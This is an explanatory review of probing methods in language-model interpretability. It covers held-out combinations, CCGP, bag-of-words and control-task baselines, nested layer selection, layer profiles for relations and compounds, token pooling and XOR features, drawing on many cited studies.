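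Probes usually do worse on a condition that was left out of their training data. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon often worked on others, but accuracy within a phenomenon was higher, by 14.0% on average at the critical word and 6.64% at the end of the sentence. The drop was larger in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), which tests probes for language learners' proficiency. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the average fell from 0.587 on familiar collections of texts to 0.379 on unfamiliar ones. As with the Gemma probe for harmful requests, the drop has several possible causes.

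Success under such a change is therefore strong evidence. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to tell ordinary English sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, then tested them on grammaticality benchmarks written by people. The probes beat the model's own sentence probabilities and also worked on other languages. For Swedish, the probe on Gemma-2-9B reached an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.66 for sentence probability. Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on a property they should not detect, a check that more studies could copy. The probes did worse than sentence probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so they were probably not picking up general oddness.

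Results are hardest to interpret when the test phrases are more deeply nested than the training phrases. Longer phrases probably take more layers to combine, as words split into more tokens do. A probe trained on "red cube" may fail on "small red cube" only because it is applied at too early a layer, so accuracy at each layer needs to be measured separately for each depth of nesting.

### Cross-condition generalisation performance

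Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode recordings of brain cells. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, proposed a measure to address it, cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). Their monkeys saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. The rules switched between two contexts without warning every 50 to 70 trials. Context, reward and correct action each had two values, so there were eight conditions.

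Any yes-or-no variable that divides the eight conditions evenly, as context does, creates two groups of four, $A$ and $B$. CCGP for that variable takes four steps:

1. Leave out one condition from each group.
2. Train a linear classifier on the other six conditions to tell the groups apart.
3. Measure its accuracy on the two conditions left out.
4. Repeat for all 16 ways of choosing those two conditions, and average.

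$$\mathrm{CCGP} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathrm{acc}\big(\text{train on } A\setminus\{a\},\, B\setminus\{b\};\ \text{test on } a, b\big)$$

One can also train on only one or two conditions from each group, but this choice changes what the test measures. Training on three conditions from each context keeps both rewards and both actions in the training data, so the test covers unseen combinations. If training uses only one from each, it may include no unrewarded trials, and the test then covers unseen values. Bernardi and colleagues use simulated data in which each condition has a random location as the reference for chance.

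High accuracy in ordinary decoding does not guarantee high CCGP. In one region of the prefrontal cortex, just after the image appeared, a classifier trained on all the conditions identified the context about 90% of the time, while CCGP was at chance. Each condition had a distinct pattern of activity, which is enough for ordinary decoding, but the difference in activity between contexts in some conditions did not predict the difference in others.

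Bernardi and colleagues trained a small artificial neural network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and a linear classifier could decode all 35 from the last hidden layer with accuracy close to 100%. But only the two divisions the network was trained to report had a cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) above the random reference. High accuracy on familiar conditions is therefore weak evidence that a network represents a variable in a general form.

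In the colour grid, computing CCGP for red against blue means training the probe on eight of the ten objects in both colours, testing it on the other two, and averaging its accuracy over the 45 ways to choose those two.

### Recovering a part or predicting a property of the pair

A probe can pass a held-out test even if the model has not combined anything. When a sentence mentions a red cube, attention only has to copy "red" to the position of "cube". The hidden state there may then encode the two words separately, and a colour probe would score perfectly on every held-out combination. That result would show where colour information is available, but it would not show whether the model has formed a concept of a red cube.

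Much of what probes find may be token identity in this sense. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models for properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter, and always tested on words absent from the probes' training data. In every model, probes could predict a word's first, last and most frequent letters from its own tokens, even when the sentence asked nothing about spelling. But about 70% of this signal was already in the token embeddings, before any layer had run. Testing on unseen words does not remove this signal, because the embeddings encode the spelling of those words too. Probes on the word's tokens could not predict its length better than a baseline that used only the word's letters, but length became readable at the end of a prompt that asked for it.

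A stricter test probes for a property that neither part has alone. Bogdan gave Llama-3.2-3b short texts such as "A leaf and a deer" and trained classifiers to predict whether the animal would eat the food. The answer for a leaf is yes with a deer and no with a lion, so neither the food nor the animal determines the answer alone. The classifiers were trained only on herbivores and tested only on carnivores, or the reverse. Every food therefore had opposite labels in training and test, so a classifier that had learned "leaf means yes" would get every leaf wrong.

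*I have been poking around with LLMs*, the forum version of the study, reports above-chance accuracy, but Bogdan first had to normalise the activations with respect to the foods. A classifier trained on the raw activations would presumably have learned the foods and failed. So the relation seems to be present, but a probe cannot pick it up directly from the unadjusted vector.

The choice of negative examples matters just as much. For analogies such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", Bogdan made two kinds of invalid versions. Swapping the second and fourth nouns pairs the seed with a chicken, which a classifier can detect from the first pair alone. Swapping the third and fourth gives "a chicken and an egg". Each pair still makes sense on its own, so a classifier has to compare them to detect the error.

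### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline shows how well a classifier performs using only the words, without the language model. The simplest such baseline is a bag of words, which records the words in a text but not their order. TF-IDF is a version that gives more weight to words that are rare in the dataset.

On "is it red?", a bag-of-words classifier scores 100% on held-out cells because "red" is in the text. No hidden state can score higher, which confirms that the question tests access to a part. On "would it eat it?", a linear bag-of-words classifier cannot get all four types of pair right. It gives each type of word one weight and predicts yes when the sum of a pair's weights passes a threshold $t$. To get both yes pairs right (plant with herbivore and meat with carnivore), the four weights must add up to more than $2t$, but the two no pairs contain the same four weights and require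 a total below $2t$.

Most real datasets lie between these extremes. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, tested whether the small model OLMo-2 1B represents moral judgements that depend on several words. The dataset has 200 pairs of sentences, such as one about lying to protect a brother and one about lying to humiliate him. The study kept both sentences of each pair in the same fold. A TF-IDF classifier scored 63%, and the protocol required a probe on the model's hidden states to score at least 10 percentage points higher. The probe reached 85.8% at layer 7.

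Two results can rank differently when each is measured relative to its floor. On a simpler dataset in which a single loaded word changes, such as "betrayed" for "greeted", probes at an early stage of training averaged 96.0% across layers, compared with 76.9% on the multi-word dataset. But the simpler dataset has a floor of 86%, so its probes were only 10 points above the floor, while the probes on the multi-word dataset were 14 points above theirs.

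Reblitz-Richardson relies most on a test that leaves out a whole construction. The pairs come in four types, in which a motive, a target, a consequence or a role changes the judgement. Probes trained on three types scored 84.8% on the fourth, while a bag of words scored 59.8%. This gap is weaker evidence of combination than it appears, because the fourth type shares almost none of its crucial words with the other three, and a bag of words cannot use words it has not seen. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all negative words, so a classifier could transfer by using that similarity without combining anything. Averaging the model's own input embeddings over each sentence would give a fairer baseline, since similar words have similar embeddings.

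Choo and colleagues included such a baseline, a separate sentence-embedding model called E5. On their main test, E5 got all three attributes right for 84.1% of requests, compared with 86.0% for a baseline using word and character sequences and 94.0% for the Llama probe. They then wrote requests with misleading wording. One asked how many cables were listed in a report titled "Current Stock", which sounds like a request for live data, but the number was in the question. On these requests, the probes on four models scored 58% to 62%, and the text baselines scored 36% to 39%. The hidden states clearly contain more information than these baselines can use, but the probes' fall from over 90% suggests that they depended partly on wording.

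Other confounds need their own baselines. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a probe on Qwen3-4B's hidden states at the end of a programming prompt to predict whether the model would write correct code. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. The probe reached 0.881, and 0.842 after prompt length was regressed out of each hidden-state dimension.

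### Untrained models and control tasks

A network with random weights also combines information from its input tokens, and a probe can sometimes use the result. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to tag parts of speech using ELMo, a recurrent language model. Accuracy was 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings. Judging by accuracy alone, training the recurrent layers seemed to have added almost nothing.

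Their control task, the random-label test behind selectivity, gives each distinct word one random tag wherever it occurs, so success depends on recognising words. Selectivity was 31.4 points for ELMo's second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, so the probe on the untrained network probably relied more on recognising words, which accuracy did not show. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than the second, at 97.2%, but lower selectivity, at 26.0 points. A peak in accuracy across layers may therefore mark the layer where words are easiest to identify rather than the one that best represents the property.

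The choice of probe matters even more. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task, almost the same as the linear probe, but it scored 92.8% on the control task, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the representation contributes nothing when labels are random. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on a control task with random tags. That score would make the probe unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The objection is fair, because hidden states encode word identity, which the control task requires. A high control score shows that memorising was possible, but it doesn't show that the probe memorised on the real task.

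In the colour grid, the matching control gives each of the 100 pairs a random colour. A probe can memorise these labels when the sentences are split at random, but it must score 10% on held-out cells because nothing in training predicts a random label for a new pair. Holding out cells already rules out the memorising that this control measures, so the control is most useful where every combination has to be in training.

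Controls can also test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will lead the model to a correct answer when copied into another run. Earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Probes trained on the real labels beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

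### Choosing the layer without the test data

Researchers usually score a probe at every layer and report the score from the best layer. If they choose that layer by its test score, the reported score tends to be too high, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to have been raised by chance.

Suppose that probes on all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 70% on new combinations. With 400 independent test sentences, each measured score has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The highest of 32 independent scores is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring layer would score about 75%. If the 400 sentences come from 20 cells, and the probe gets either all or none of a cell's sentences right, the standard deviation is about 10 points and the highest-scoring layer would score about 91%. The overestimate is smaller in practice because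 neighbouring layers make correlated errors.

The size of the reduction varies widely. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases, an intermediate layer had seemed to beat the model's output only because of how the layer was chosen. Acharya and colleagues found an inflation of just 0.001 to 0.019 in their language models. The precaution takes little effort, and nobody can tell beforehand whether the inflation will be large or small.

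The standard solution is nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer using only the training data. Di Cicco made 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks. Within each training part, Di Cicco used a five-fold split to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights, then retrained the probe on the whole training part and evaluated it once on the test tasks.

For held-out combinations, the inner split must hold out cells as well. If the validation data consist of new sentences about familiar pairs, they favour the layer where pairs are easiest to recognise, which need not be the layer where colour carries over to new objects. In the colour grid, with its five sets of 20 cells, the procedure is:

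1. Set one set aside as the test.
2. Hold out each of the other four sets in turn, train a probe at every layer on the remaining 60 cells, and average each layer's four scores.
3. Take the layer with the highest average, train again on all 80 cells, and score the 20 test cells once.
4. Repeat with each of the five sets as the test, and report the average score together with the layers chosen.

Di Cicco searched layers 29 to 36, and the procedure picked layer 30 in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. All eight layers scored within half a point of each other, so there is no good reason to call any one of them the layer where the model represents correctness.

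## Following phrases and relations through the layers

A concept's scores across all layers show where it becomes readable, where it is easiest to read, and whether it stays readable up to the output. Picking one layer loses most of this information. Several studies have measured scores across layers for phrases and relations. In the clearest comparison, relations become readable later than the properties of single words. Researchers disagree about whether a model puts a phrase together at any particular layer.

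### Making and reading a profile

To make a layer-by-layer profile for "would the deer eat the leaf?", a researcher runs every text through the model, saves the hidden state at the same token after each layer, and trains a separate probe on each layer's states. All the probes use the same examples and folds, so differences between layers cannot come from the data. A text-only baseline doesn't depend on the layer, so it appears as a flat line on the plot.

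The curve's onset is the first layer where it clearly rises above the baseline, and its peak is the highest point. The curve may fall after the peak because later blocks have added other material, such as the prediction of the next token, that makes the concept harder for a linear probe to pick out, even if the model has not deleted the information. Researchers can also probe the output of each attention or feed-forward block before it is added to the residual stream, which separates what that block contributes from what has accumulated in the stream so far.

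Layer numbers aren't directly comparable between models of different depths. Layer 10 is 36% of the way through a 28-layer model but 13% of the way through an 80-layer one. Papers also differ in whether layer 0 is the token embeddings or the output of the first block.

### From single items to analogies

Bogdan's study of very short texts compares concepts of increasing size in one model, the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B. For single items, it used texts of the form "An apple" and trained classifiers to predict properties such as whether the object is edible. It tested 300 objects and 20 properties, with a separate classifier for each property and six-fold cross-validation. Accuracy at the last token peaked in layers 2 to 7, declined, then rose again in the final layers.

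Relations between two items peaked later, in layers 8 to 12. These included how likely people think an object is to be found in a scene, how closely related they think two objects are, and whether an animal would eat a food. Analogies between four items peaked in layers 10 to 15.

| Concept | Example text | Peak layers (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Property of one item | "An apple" | 2–7 |
| Relation between two items | "A leaf and a deer" | 8–12 |
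| Analogy between four items | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | 10–15 |

The gap between one item and two is easy to explain. The stored embedding for "apple" probably holds much of the information that an apple is edible, so the model doesn't need to combine anything. It cannot represent a relation until attention has brought in the other item. The gap between relations and analogies is less certain, because the tests differ in their words and their difficulty. The fairest comparison uses the same fifty analogies for both. A classifier that judged the first pair from the second noun peaked around layer 10, and one that judged the whole analogy from the fourth noun peaked around layer 12, which is a small difference. Grammar did not follow a neat order either. Past, present and future tense were easiest to tell apart in layers 3 to 5, whereas simple and perfect tenses became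 easier to tell apart up to layer 14 and remained so. Bogdan considered the grammar results inconclusive.

The depth of a peak depends on how far the reading position is from the concept as well as on how complicated the concept is, so a late peak does not necessarily indicate an abstract concept. In a further experiment, Bogdan put about 100 words of filler after each short text and read the hidden state at the last filler word, "explore". The classifiers still scored well above chance on the original items, even for simple properties, but the peaks moved to deeper layers. Filler placed before the text had almost no effect, so input length did not cause the shift.

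In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies peaked in layers 12 to 16 and again in layers 25 to 33. Both peaks were clearest in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Between the peaks, items buried behind filler became easier to read, and in the residual stream these items were clearest around layer 35. Bogdan suggests two untested explanations. The model may first process short fragments and then the wider context, or it may pause to update the fragments with information from the rest of the text.

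The double peak also appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, a 236-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Bogdan attributes the pattern to scale because the 3B model never showed it, but the evidence is weak, since only two of the three large models did. It is also unclear which of the two peaks corresponds to the single peak in the small model. The first is closer by layer number, but the second is closer as a share of depth, at 31–41% compared with 29–43% for two-item relations in the small model.

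### Relations that no word expresses

The meaning of a noun-noun compound includes a relation between the nouns that no word states. A mountain breeze is located in the mountains, a storm breeze happens during a storm, and a mountain magazine is about mountains. *How Is a "Kitchen Chair" like a "Farm Horse"?* (Ormerod, Martínez del Rincón and Devereux, 2024) tests whether hidden states reflect such relations, using 300 compounds in 60 groups of five. Each group has a target, such as "mountain breeze", and four compounds that share one of its nouns. Two of these have the same relation as the target ("kitchen breeze" and "mountain cabin") and two have a different one ("storm breeze" and "mountain magazine").

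They used representational similarity analysis, which needs no trained classifier. For each layer, they made a table of how dissimilar the vectors of every two compounds were, and correlated it with a second table that contained 0 for pairs with the same relation and 1 for pairs with different relations. A positive correlation means that compounds with the same relation tend to have more similar vectors. Because the compounds in a group share nouns in a balanced way, a shared word alone should not produce this correlation.

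As a control, Ormerod and colleagues put the two nouns into separate sentences ("It is a mountain", "It is a breeze") and averaged the vectors. If the relation came only from what each noun suggests by itself, these averages should match human judgements as well as the compound vectors do. In the models that represented the relations best, the compound vectors matched substantially better. In every layer, compound vectors from the four English-language models also matched human judgements better than those from a multilingual and a Japanese model.

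The models in that study let tokens attend in both directions. In *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models*, Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on four models whose tokens attend only to earlier tokens: GPT-2, Phi-1, Llama-3.2-3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They added a word after each compound, as in "It is a mountain stream and", and drew separate profiles for the first noun, the second noun and the added word.

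The correlation was highest at the added word, lower at the second noun and lowest at the first. No plotted value exceeded 0.25. So although the last token is the best place to read a word split into several tokens, it may not be the best place to read the meaning of a phrase. One possible reason is that the text up to "stream" does not show whether the compound is finished. At the added word, the correlation fell in the last layer of all four models, as expected if that layer mostly encodes the next token.

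The small correlation at the first noun cannot reflect a combined meaning, because the hidden state there has no information about the second noun. It probably arises because "mountain" and "kitchen" are both places and "storm" is not. This level, rather than zero, is therefore the right baseline for the profile at the second noun.

Kendrick and colleagues also trained linear regressions to predict more detailed ratings. For 60 of the compounds, 34 people had judged how well each of 18 relations fitted, giving each compound a list of 18 numbers. The researchers trained the regression on 58 compounds and tested whether its predictions for the other two could be matched to the correct compounds, repeating this for all 1,770 possible pairs. For GPT-2 and the DeepSeek model, the regression did better when the nouns had appeared together than when they had appeared in separate sentences. For Phi-1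 and Llama-3.2-3B, it did about equally well either way.

Kendrick and colleagues infer that Phi-1 and Llama learned about these relations during training, whereas the other two models derive them from context. But individual nouns may be enough to indicate the relation, since "gas" and "propane" both suggest fuel, whatever noun follows. The test also succeeds when the nouns are in separate sentences, so it cannot show whether Llama combines them.

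### Merging the tokens of a phrase

Instead of reading the hidden states, one can alter them and see whether the model still works. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, did this with a method they call Constituent-Aware Pooling. They ran a model up to a chosen layer, merged the vectors of all the tokens in each word or phrase into one vector, and let the model continue with the shorter sequence. With averaging, a unit that runs from token $s$ to token $e$ becomes

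$$\bar{h}^{\,\ell} = \frac{1}{e-s+1}\sum_{t=s}^{e} h_t^{\ell}$$

Other ways of merging a phrase's token vectors were to sum them, take the maximum of each coordinate, or keep only the last token's vector. A parser identified the phrases. The reasoning is that if the model already treats a phrase as one unit at that layer, merging its tokens should do little damage.

Aljaafari and colleagues tested eight models, ranging from 124 million to 8 billion parameters, on naming a word from its definition, giving a synonym, and giving a more general term. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly before merging, so every loss in accuracy is measured from 100%. The table gives the losses on definitions, in percentage points, by the depth of the merging.

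| Merged units | Model | 1% depth | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, averaged | GPT2-large | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Words, averaged | Qwen2.5-3B | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Words, averaged | Llama3-8B | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Words, averaged | Gemma-2B | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| Phrases, averaged | GPT2-large | 89.9 | 78.2 | 42.1 | 24.2 |
| Phrases, averaged | Qwen2.5-3B | 94.4 | 89.9 | 74.7 | 62.2 |
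| Phrases, last token kept | GPT2-large | 91.1 | 86.3 | 32.8 | 2.1 |
| Phrases, last token kept | Qwen2.5-3B | 89.2 | 88.2 | 39.9 | 2.4 |

Merging words does little harm in most models after the early layers, but merging phrases is very damaging until late in the network. The loss doesn't suddenly disappear at any layer. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models compose meaning gradually over many layers rather than at a single one.

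They offer an explanation from information theory. Training directly scores only the final layer's next-token predictions, so earlier layers don't have to finish combining words. Common tokenisers also merge sequences that often occur together, which leaves neighbouring tokens with less information in common. Averaging two such tokens in an early layer therefore loses information that the model would have combined later. This explanation fits the larger losses in early layers, but the experiments do not test it directly.

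The losses also have causes unrelated to phrase composition. In the last column, at 100% depth, the model has almost nothing left to compute, yet Qwen2.5-3B loses 62.2 points when phrases are averaged, compared with 2.4 when the last token's vector is kept. The model predicts its answer from the final position, and averaging probably mixes that position with its neighbours, which damages the prediction whether or not the model had composed the phrase. Losses should also shrink with depth regardless of composition, because fewer layers remain to be disrupted.

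To check whether any unfamiliar input would lower accuracy as much, Aljaafari and colleagues merged random groups of tokens instead of words. In a version of GPT2-large fine-tuned on the task, accuracy at 25% depth was 92.3% with words and 37.0% with random groups. At 75% depth, it was 96.7% and 77.9%. They take the difference as evidence that the losses in accuracy reflect linguistic structure. The difference suggests that the model treats words as units to some extent, but it does not explain why accuracy still falls when the merged units are real words or phrases. In another control, they copied the merged vector to every position of the word so that the sequence kept its length. Accuracy fell to between 3.0% and 32.0%, so these models are very sensitive to unusual patterns of hidden states.

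The effect also depends heavily on the task. Averaging words at 25% depth lowers Llama3-8B's score by 5.9 points on definitions and 83.5 on synonyms. A definition contains many words that point to the answer, while a synonym question contains only one. The models were also poor at these tasks even without averaging. GPT2-small gave the expected synonym for only 2.59% of words, which leaves about 200 questions to test.

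Aljaafari and colleagues report that larger models are more fragile, but their results differ between model families. Qwen's average loss on definitions at 25% depth rose from 10.03 points with 1.5 billion parameters to 13.55 with 3 billion, while Llama's 3B model lost more than its 8B model.

### Why a peak is not a point of assembly

The findings of a clear peak at layers 8 to 12 and of no single layer of composition are compatible because the two methods measure different things. Suppose that in "A leaf and a deer", the hidden state at "deer" already encodes at layer 10 that the deer would eat the leaf. A probe at that position will succeed. Later tokens may still depend on the separate vector at "leaf", for example to repeat the word or to answer a question about its colour. Averaging the phrase's hidden states at layer 10 destroys that vector, so the model could lose accuracy even though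 the relation was fully readable.

The peak is also weak evidence about where the model computed the relation, because accuracy can keep rising after the computation if later layers strengthen the signal or make it easier to decode with a linear probe. Split words in Llama2-7B showed a delay of roughly ten layers.

The onset, the first layer where the probe scores above chance, is more informative. A linear probe cannot compute whether the animal would eat the food from separate representations of the two, so a score above chance means that some earlier block has begun to combine them. If the test rules out other cues, the onset therefore marks the latest point at which the combining could have started, but it does not show where the combining ends.

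The results are compatible if relations become available at the last token in the first half of the network while the model goes on using the individual tokens for much longer. They would conflict only if the relation were built in layers 8 to 12 and the separate words were no longer needed after that. Bogdan's data do not support that view, and the pooling results make it unlikely, though the models and tasks differ too much for a direct test.

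### Intervals instead of a best layer

If a concept takes several layers to form, it may be better to report a range of layers. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, proposes a way to do this. For each concept, there are 250 pairs of contrasting texts, such as credible and non-credible ones. At every layer $\ell$, the separation between the two classes $A$ and $B$ is

$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar{h}_A^{\ell} - \bar{h}_B^{\ell} \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A^{\ell} + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B^{\ell}\right)}}$$

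Separation is the distance between the average vectors of the two classes, divided by a measure of how widely the vectors within each class are spread. If the averages move from 2 to 6 units apart while the spread grows from 4 to 6, separation rises from 0.5 to 1. Each peak in the curve of separation across layers has a zone that extends to the lowest points on either side or to the end of the network.

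Henry applied this to seven concepts, including negation, causation and temporal order, in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The models had an average of 2.20 zones per concept. In the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, for example, temporal order peaked at layers 4 and 12, while sentiment peaked only at layer 10. In the 32-layer OPT-2.7B, causation peaked at layers 1, 4 and 23. Reporting only the best layer for each concept would miss half of these six peaks.

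The directions that separate the classes also differ between peaks. In 34 cases with several zones, the average cosine between the directions at the shallow and deep peaks ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. A probe trained at one peak may therefore not work at the other, even though the label is the same at both. It is unresolved whether these are two representations or one whose direction changes gradually.

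Henry points out in a companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), that the direction may still be turning at the peak. Probing at the first layer after a zone was more precise than probing at its peak in 341 of 493 cases. But in a comparison that controlled for depth, the advantage appeared in only 263 of 493, which is not significantly more than half. So most of the benefit seems to come from probing deeper, not from waiting for the direction to settle.

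Zones describe a curve well, but finding one is not evidence that a concept forms there, because every layer belongs to a zone by definition. In GPT2-XL, the single zone for causation covers all 48 layers. The number of zones also depends on the settings. Lowering the minimum peak height from 10% to 0.5% of the maximum raised the total across the seven concepts in GPT2-XL from 7 to 10.

Henry reports that none of the proposal's seven advance predictions has been confirmed. Henry predicted that concepts would appear in a similar order in different models, and the first version of the paper reported a median rank correlation of 0.473. The second version withdraws that figure and gives 0.05, or 0.43 if each concept's main zone is the one with the highest peak instead of the highest overall score. Henry also predicted that shallow peaks reflect individual words and deep peaks reflect combinations,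 but the test found no difference, as the directions at both had a cosine of only about 0.02 with the embeddings of relevant words. Removing the direction at a layer does reduce the separation later in the network, but in a small test of the models' outputs, removing it at peaks had no greater effect than removing it at matched control layers.

### Layer roles in models trained on an artificial grammar

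With ordinary language models, nobody knows exactly which combinations were in the training data or what structure the text has. In *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, Liu (2025) avoided both problems by training small transformers on sequences from the Random Hierarchy Model. This is an artificial grammar that starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces every symbol with a group of others. Three rounds of replacement with groups of two produce eight-token sequences whose tree structure is known.

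Liu compared causal models, whose tokens attend only to earlier ones, with masked models, whose tokens attend in both directions. The models had up to six layers, numbered 0 to 5 in the main comparison. For each layer, a specialisation score measures how much attention varies with the tokens' places in the tree. Liu computed the scores on familiar sequences, new sequences, new combinations of known rules, and sequences with unusual symbol frequencies at different levels of the tree.

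| Model and layer | New combinations of known rules | Changed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, layer 0 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Causal, layer 1 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Masked, layer 5 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Liu concludes that composition happens in the earliest layer of causal models and the last layer of masked models. For the masked models, layer 5 does score highest in both tests. For the causal models, the highest-scoring layer depends on the test, and on new combinations it is layer 1. It is safer to conclude that causal models specialise early, and that the layer where composition happens in a BERT-like model is a poor guide to where it happens in a GPT-like one.

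The scores describe attention patterns and don't directly measure how often the model answers correctly, although Liu treats the equal values of 0.51 as comparable performance. They also don't show at which layers a probe could read the tree structure, because a layer can attend according to that structure without any probe being able to read it from the layer's output.

Specialisation also changed during training. In the first 5,000 steps, while the models memorised sequences, the average score rose from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 0.6. It stayed there until about step 15,000, while they learned to handle new sequences of the familiar kind. Between then and step 35,000, when the harder forms of generalisation emerged, the causal models' average fell to about 0.5, perhaps because one layer took over more of the processing. As Liu acknowledges, this is only a correlation, and interventions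 would be needed to show that specialisation causes generalisation.

### Testing a probe on deeper trees

None of these profiles shows whether a read-out fitted to small structures works on larger ones. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, tested this with trees. They gave a model a small binary tree with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between two nodes, or through three nodes in order. They then took the hidden states at the node numbers in the model's final answer and reduced each to 10 dimensions. One probe predicted how many steps apart two nodes are in the tree:

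$$\hat{d}(i,j) = \lVert B x_i - B x_j \rVert$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the reduced hidden states and $B$ is a learned matrix. A second, linear probe predicted how far a node is from the root, its depth in the tree.

In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model (a version of Qwen trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1), both probes worked best around layers 25 to 35. They did better on the 88.5% of questions that the model answered correctly. Dawes and colleagues trained the probes on trees with one or two levels below the root, then applied them to trees with three or four levels, some with missing branches.

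The distance probe still ranked distances well on larger trees, though its absolute errors grew. The depth probe's correlation with the true depths was only about 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that distance can be read from two nodes alone, whereas depth requires a stable reference to the root. But the depth probe was weak even on small trees, where its best correlation over all test examples was 0.37, which means that much of its weakness was not caused by the larger trees.

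Word order may be a simpler explanation for the success with distance. On a shortest path, the number of steps between two nodes in the tree equals the number of places between them in the written answer. Half of the questions asked for a single shortest path, so a probe could have predicted distance from word order, which works equally well in deeper trees. Dawes and colleagues' comparison with probes trained on shuffled nodes does not rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link with word order. In the other half of the questions, the path can double back, and testing only nodes on opposite sides of such a turn would separate the two explanations.

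Dawes and colleagues also looked for trees in less artificial tasks, but they trained new probes for these instead of transferring the old ones. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they used another language model to label which reasoning steps depended on which. The best correlations for the 14B reasoning model were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth. On questions about trees from the HiBench benchmark, they were 0.37 for distance and 0.91 for depth at layer 30. In both tasks, the probes recovered depth better than distance, the reverse of the result on deeper synthetic trees.

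Some evidence suggests that the model uses these directions. On GSM8K problems that the reasoning model had solved, removing the distance probe's directions lowered accuracy by 5.49 points, while removing an equal number of random directions lowered it by 2.75. For a 14B chat model, the losses were 33.77 and 6.23 points. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the layers without separate validation data, so all the best-layer figures are probably somewhat high.

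## Why a readable concept can fail on new combinations

A probe fitted at the right token and layer can score almost perfectly and still fail on new combinations of familiar parts. The hidden state may encode a concept differently depending on what accompanies it, or the probe may have relied on something else in the data. A probe may even score highly on an untrained network, because almost anything can be read from a wide enough network with random weights.

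### XOR features

The XOR of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. For example, if the speaker is always Alice or Bob, the XOR of "the speaker is Alice" and "the statement contains 'not'" is true of Alice's statements without a "not" and Bob's statements with one. A language model has no obvious use for this XOR.

A linear probe cannot detect the XOR of two features from their separate directions, for the same reason that a linear bag-of-words classifier cannot correctly classify which animals would eat which foods. Without a third direction for the XOR, the probe can classify at most three of the four combinations of feature values correctly, which is 75% accuracy if the combinations are equally common.

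Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that language models often have this third direction even when it has no evident use. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thought this absurd and ran experiments in 2024 to refute it. He gave Llama-2-13B true and false statements about which country a city is in, some of them negated, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar". Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". He applied linear probes to the hidden state at the final full stop after layer 14. The probes detected every XOR he tried with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, including the XOR of whether the text begins with "Alice:" and whether it contains "not".

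Other attempts found weaker evidence of an XOR direction. A researcher who used a different model, with the sentiment of Amazon reviews as one of the features, got over 90% probe accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR. A probe can reach 75% even when there is no XOR direction. In the small model Pythia-70M, XOR accuracy passed 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

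It is still unclear why the XORs are there. Marks repeated the test after shuffling the model's weights, and concluded that chance in a high-dimensional space did not explain them. A more plausible suggestion is that the model computes both features with some of the same attention heads and neurons, so the vector for one feature shifts slightly when the other is present. If the shift is systematic, a probe can use it to detect the XOR.

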